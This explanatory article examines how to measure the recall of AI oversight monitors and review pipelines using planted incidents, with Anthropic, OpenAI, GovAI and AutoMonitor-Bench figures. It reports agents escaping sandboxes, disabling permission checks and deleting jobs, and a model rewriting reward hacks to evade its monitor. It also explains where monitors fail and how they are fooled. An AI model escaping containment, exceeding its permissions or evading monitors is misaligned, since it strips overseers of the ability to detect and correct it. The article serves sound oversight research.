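Developers can directly measure how often a monitor misses incidents by testing it on *planted incidents*, which are constructed or replayed examples already known to be incidents. A random sample of ordinary traffic may contain no incidents, but 200 planted ones give a fairly precise estimate of recall. However, this estimate is for planted incidents, and real ones may be harder to catch.

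### How testers make and score planted incidents

In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes tests with several kinds of known incident:

- People wrote harmful transcripts by hand, including five from an internal exercise.
- A model without the usual refusals played a misaligned character and wrote out its reasoning about high-stakes work such as coding.
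- Researchers trained *model organisms*, models that misbehave by design, and recorded what they did.
- Agents received an ordinary task along with a secret harmful one, as in the benchmark SHADE-Arena.
- Anthropic replayed real internal transcripts in which a model had acted recklessly or created a security risk.

The simplest test gives each transcript directly to the monitor and counts the flags. A more demanding test mixes the transcripts into live traffic, so they also have to get through every stage after the monitor. The tester keeps a private list of the planted cases, and someone with access to it must stop any escalation of a planted case before anyone acts on it. Otherwise test data can be mistaken for real data, as happened at NORAD at least three times in 18 months.

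A monitor's score depends on what counts as a catch. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads only what the model writes, including its reasoning, flagged 96% of a set of SHADE-Arena conversations but 72% of the synthetic reasoning cases. Some of that gap may arise because a conversation counts as caught if the monitor flags any part of it, while each synthetic case is a single response.

Anthropic used a looser rule when it tested its monitoring of training runs. The test used examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. A trick counted as detected if the monitor flagged it often enough to rate it a severe issue, and about 90% of the tricks met that standard. This is not recall per transcript, because the monitor could miss many instances of a trick that a model repeats thousands of times and still flag it often enough. The monitor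 was unreliable on some tricks that involved doing only the graded part of a task, and it also had trouble with a wrong answer stated so confidently that an AI grader accepted it.

### Recall of the monitor and of the whole pipeline

Suppose a tester plants 200 incidents in live traffic and tracks each one. The monitor flags 190. An automatic filter then discards 40 of those flags as likely false alarms, and human reviewers escalate 135 of the remaining 150.

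| Stage | Planted incidents remaining | Share of the previous stage | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in traffic | 200 | | 100% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 190 | 95% | 95% |
| Sent to a human reviewer | 150 | 79% | 75% |
| Escalated by the reviewer | 135 | 90% | 67.5% |

The monitor's recall is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 98%. The pipeline's recall is 67.5%, with an interval of about 61% to 74%. A company that published only the monitor's recall would describe the monitor accurately but omit that nearly a third of the incidents end without a response.

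The table also shows that improving the filter would help most. A filter that discarded no real incidents would raise the pipeline's recall to 85.5%. A perfect monitor would raise it only to 71%, because the filter and the reviewers would still lose the same shares of the real incidents that reach them.

Partial coverage lowers recall further, to 54% if only 80% of incidents occur in traffic that the monitor examines. If a fifth of the escalations come too late to prevent the harm, the pipeline stops only 43% of incidents.

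Testing the reviewers takes some care because people miss more targets when targets are rare. The example monitor from the base-rate calculations raises 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine are real. If the tester planted all 200 incidents on one day and the monitor flagged 180 of them, the share of alarms showing an incident would rise from 0.9% to about 16%. Reviewers would probably notice, and might read more carefully than usual. Planting five a day would raise the share only to about 1.3%, but the test would take 40 days.

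### Anthropic's results, stage by stage

Most of Anthropic's April results cover only the first stage of its pipeline. The table shows two versions of the monitor that reads both the prompt and the response. The older version outputs a verdict immediately, and the newer one writes out its reasoning first.

| Cases | Older version flagged | Newer version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
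| Transcripts that people wrote for an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Secret side tasks that Mythos Preview completed on Minimal-LinuxBench | 70% | 93% |
| Hard cases from the benchmark MonitorBench | 90% | 87% |
| The same, after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 68% | 63% |
| The same, with another 200,000 harmless tokens afterwards | 5% | 32% |
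| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The newer version did better on most of the constructed cases but caught one fewer of the seven real ones. A difference of one transcript could easily be chance, and catching five of seven is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 29% to 96%. The newer version also flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic, though Anthropic measured the two rates at different times.

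Long transcripts lowered recall sharply. Anthropic considers the last MonitorBench test less like its real setup, because its monitor runs many times during a long transcript and can read a harmful action soon after it happens. The 32% result is more relevant to a developer who runs a monitor only once, at the end of a task.

Anthropic tested its second stage much less than its first. The second stage discards about 95% of the flags and summarises the rest, and researchers read roughly 50 transcripts a week. When Anthropic added the five transcripts from its internal exercise to a day of traffic, the second stage kept four of the five. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 28% to 99%. Anthropic acknowledged that it regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

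These losses also affected two real incidents, in which Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrated on a list of especially dangerous behaviours. The pipeline did catch several of the model's most important dangerous actions, along with some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

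Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has newer figures. According to the blogger thezvi's post *Anthropic Risk Report*, the second stage now cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it lost most of the true positives. If it kept 40% of real incidents (an illustrative figure), a flag that survived it would be 74 times stronger evidence of an incident than a flag from the first stage alone (0.4 × 185). But even if the first stage caught 95% of incidents, only 38% would reach a person.

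A pipeline with such low recall can still be useful if a model misbehaves several times. Anthropic argued in April that a model willing to attack would probably do so more than once. If the model decides independently at each of many opportunities, the chance that it attacks exactly once is at most about 37%, whatever its attack rate. A pipeline with 38% recall would have about a 91% chance of catching at least one of five attacks.

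That calculation treats each miss as independent. thezvi points out that random losses in the second stage would probably be tolerable, but predictable ones would be a real problem. If the filter always discards a certain kind of attack, five attempts are no more likely to be caught than one. The argument also applies only to harm that people can undo after the first catch.

### What outsiders can check

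GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 fellowship study, examines what companies disclose about their offline monitoring of agents. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about theirs. Both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, but GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge how well either system works overall.

It objects to Anthropic's reporting because later filters can discard flagged attacks, so a flag rate doesn't show how many reach a human reviewer. The April test partly addresses this, but five transcripts are far too few to settle the question.

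OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. In a hypothetical set of 60 obvious and 40 subtle incidents, a monitor that catches all the obvious ones but only 10 of the subtle ones has a recall of 70%. If employees report 30 of the obvious incidents, this monitor will have flagged all 30. A monitor that caught only the obvious incidents would also have flagged all 30.

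GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they are supposed to represent.

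In the example with 200 planted incidents, the second figure would be 75% and the third 90%. Neither is informative unless the company also follows the fifth recommendation.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists Anthropic's monitoring coverage by type of traffic. The monitor that reads both prompts and responses checks 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If Anthropic selects actions independently of one another, the chance of checking at least one of ten actions is 94% at the higher rate and 2% at the lower one. A second monitor adds some coverage, because everything it flags also goes to the first.

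A test on planted transcripts can't reveal incidents in traffic that no monitor reads. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by offline monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

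The third recommendation concerns people, about whom companies have published much less. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations caught misaligned behaviour or led to effective fixes.

### AutoMonitor-Bench

Outsiders can use a public benchmark to compare monitors on the same cases, but not to compare the pipelines that companies build around them. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open. Each model read a task and a response, then judged whether the response contained misbehaviour. The benchmark has 1,505 pairs, each with one bad and one harmless response to the same task, which makes it harder for a monitor to succeed by reacting to the topic alone.

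Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and open models generally missed more. False alarm rates, the share of harmless responses flagged, also varied widely. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed relatively little but raised somewhat more false alarms. Two Llama models flagged many harmless responses.

The results differed by type of misbehaviour:

| Type | Example | Number of responses, half of them harmless | Misses | False alarms |
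|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | Writing insecure code | 1,172 | Lowest | Rose sharply when monitors had to quote evidence |
| Sycophancy and bias | Adopting a wrong answer that the user suggested | 962 | High | Low |
| Specification gaming | Exploiting a loophole in how someone will grade the work | 876 | Moderate, varied widely between models | Moderate, varied widely between models |

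Monitors missed fewer safety violations when asked to quote evidence, but the request also seems to have made them more likely to find something suspicious in harmless responses. It helped little with sycophancy, perhaps because a hint that influences the whole argument often leaves no single passage to quote.

Across the 22 models, those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates. The correlation was −0.54, which accounts for about 29% of the variation, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.78 to −0.15. Part of this correlation probably reflects differences in the models' thresholds for calling something misbehaviour. But some models were better overall. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast balanced the two errors comparatively well, while many models had higher rates of both errors than at least one other model.

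The false alarm rates can't show whether a monitor would be practical on real traffic, because half the benchmark's responses are bad and incidents in real traffic are far rarer. By the rule of three, a monitor that flagged none of the 1,505 harmless responses could still have a false positive rate of up to 0.2%, or 2,000 false alarms per million transcripts.

The harmless cases may also be unusually difficult. In the sycophancy tests, for instance, the harmless response came from a model that had received the same misleading hint and did not follow it. Most ordinary traffic contains nothing so suspicious. In the specification gaming tests, however, the bad responses were probably easier to recognise than in real use, because the researchers kept only the ones that two experts agreed were gaming the task.

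Yang and colleagues mostly chose models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, since monitoring is expensive at scale. These models were cheap even in January 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the miss rates are a poor estimate of how often the best current monitors miss misbehaviour. The differences in miss rates between types of misbehaviour may hold for longer.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

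OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring on records from its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated environment. The alert came more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

This is good evidence that the new monitoring closes the gap that allowed this incident, but it can't show how people would have responded to the alert. In June, responders correctly traced an alarm to the same hacking test and let the test continue. A replay also provides little evidence about false alarms unless the developer runs the same monitors on harmless tests.

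In the September breach through the domain name system, which OpenAI's monitoring caught as it happened, the model's task was to identify the writer of a blog post. When its search tool did not provide enough information, it contacted an outside chatbot, first asking for the capital of France and later sending 18 more questions. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives the times on 20 September from OpenAI's technical report:

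| Time | Event | Minutes since the outside reply |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The model received a reply from outside | 0 |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raised a top-priority alarm | 12 |
| 10:05 | A person acknowledged the alarm | 15 |
| 12:34 | The run apparently ended | 164 |

Detection and human review were fast, but the run apparently continued for about two and a half hours after somebody had seen the alarm. GovAI wants companies to publish their time to detection, which would be 12 minutes here. Stopping the behaviour took over ten times longer, and that delay may matter more for an agent that can do harm quickly.

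The September catch is in one way stronger evidence than the replay, because nobody could have adjusted the monitors to fit an incident that had not yet happened. But it doesn't give a recall figure either. According to DonanımHaber, OpenAI later searched and found similar earlier attempts, some of which its security systems had not properly detected.

### Why known incidents make recall look too high

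A single replay can establish very little about recall. If a monitor catches all n known incidents, and these are a random sample of the kind it needs to catch, the 95% lower limit for its recall is

0.05^(1/n)

If a monitor catches every planted or replayed incident in a test, the 95% lower confidence bound on its recall is only 5% after one incident and 47% after four. Showing with the same confidence that recall is at least 95% takes about 60 incidents without a miss.

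Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents that the company already knew about. Even the lower limit of 47% on the search's detection rate is probably too high, because the people who designed the search knew what those incidents looked like.

Known incidents are rarely a random sample of all incidents. An incident becomes known because an employee, an outsider or a detector noticed it, and whatever made it noticeable may also make it easier for the monitor to detect. The test leaves out the incidents that everyone missed, which the developer most needs to learn about.

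Developers also improve their monitors after an incident. If they adjust a monitor's instructions until it flags the old transcript, a successful replay shows that the adjustment worked on that transcript, but not that the monitor would catch an agent that reached the same goal in another way.

Training experiments by Yang and colleagues show how much a monitor's miss rate can differ between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of incident. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise safety and permission violations in code. On new examples of the same kind, its miss rate fell from 59% to zero, with a 3% false alarm rate. But it missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks. Training on all their data raised the miss rate on unfamiliar specification gaming from 49% to 70%. Training on sycophancy questions reduced misses almost everywhere, but mostly because the monitor flagged most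 responses, including 64% to 93% of harmless ones.

A monitor that follows written instructions may be less specialised than a small model with this kind of training, so the loss could be smaller. In both cases, the developer can remedy this by setting aside some known incidents for the final test and not looking at them while improving the monitor. The developer should also set aside whole types of incident, because new examples of a familiar type would not have exposed the 86% miss rate.

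### Do planted incidents resemble real ones?

Recall estimates from planted incidents are accurate only if the monitor catches real incidents about as often. This may not hold for Anthropic's newer monitor, which flagged all the synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour but only five of the seven real ones. Seven cases are too few to prove a difference, but the mistaken job deletions suggest how one could arise. People usually write planted incidents and design filters from much the same list of dangers they have already thought of. The test then shows that the pipeline finds what its designers expected, but the pipeline can still miss an incident that was not on the list, such as an accidental deletion.

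The mix of incidents also affects the result. Let wₖ be the share of real incidents that belong to type k, and rₖ the monitor's recall for that type. Overall recall is

recall = Σ wₖrₖ

Suppose a monitor catches 100% of deliberate sabotage and 70% of reckless mistakes. If 80% of the planted incidents are sabotage but 80% of real incidents are reckless mistakes, its measured recall is 94% and its true recall is 76%. Reporting recall separately for each type lets readers apply whatever mix they think is realistic.

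Small changes in how an incident is written can affect detection as much as the type of incident does. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite reward hacks so that Anthropic's training monitor would be less likely to notice them. With one attempt, the model lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as detected. When the model could revise repeatedly and read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks no longer counted as detected. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically difficult because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

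Planted incidents can also be harder to catch than real ones. An outside tester from METR found a strategy that the monitor caught almost 0% of the time, but a model would have to know about or discover that weakness to exploit it. The catch rate for attacks designed to defeat the monitor is therefore close to a worst case, and averaging it with the rate for ordinary planted incidents would produce a number that doesn't measure performance on either.

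Some incidents appear only in particular circumstances, which a short test may not recreate. Anthropic trained a model organism to put bugs in code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit, which tests a model's behaviour before release, missed the problem, but the monitor flagged the harmful behaviour when it occurred. Developers can use planted transcripts to test whether a monitor flags harmful behaviour, even if they don't know how to make a model misbehave.

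To check whether planted transcripts resemble real ones, developers can mix the two and ask reviewers to pick out the planted ones. If reviewers can do this reliably, the monitor may also be reacting to signs that the transcripts are artificial. Developers can also start from real sessions and change only the harmful step, which preserves the length and clutter of ordinary work. Whenever a real incident comes to light another way, they can check whether the pipeline caught it and compare the result with the recall predicted from planted incidents. This last check is slow, but it is the only one that uses real incidents.

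### Fictitious weapons in airport X-rays

Airports use a similar test for people, called *threat image projection*. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals that the weapon was fake. The tests happen during ordinary work, so screeners face the usual boredom and time pressure, unlike in a classroom exam. An AI company could test the people who review its alarms in the same way.

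Airports can use the method to test screeners without telling them when to pay attention, but the scores may not carry over to real weapons. A pasted image can look slightly wrong among the objects around it, and a screener who has seen the whole library of images may recognise a picture without getting better at finding weapons. Airports can't check the scores directly because they don't know how many real weapons screeners missed. Covert testers who carry mock weapons through a checkpoint can provide some of the missing evidence. They also test what happens after the screener sees something, such as whether anyone finds the weapon when searching the bag.

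Such tests may help most with the targets they include most often, as Becker and colleagues found in the laboratory. Screeners who mostly see projected guns may improve little at spotting an unfamiliar explosive. Similarly, if a library of test incidents consists mostly of stolen passwords and sabotaged code, AI reviewers would get little practice at recognising an agent that has merely misunderstood its instructions.
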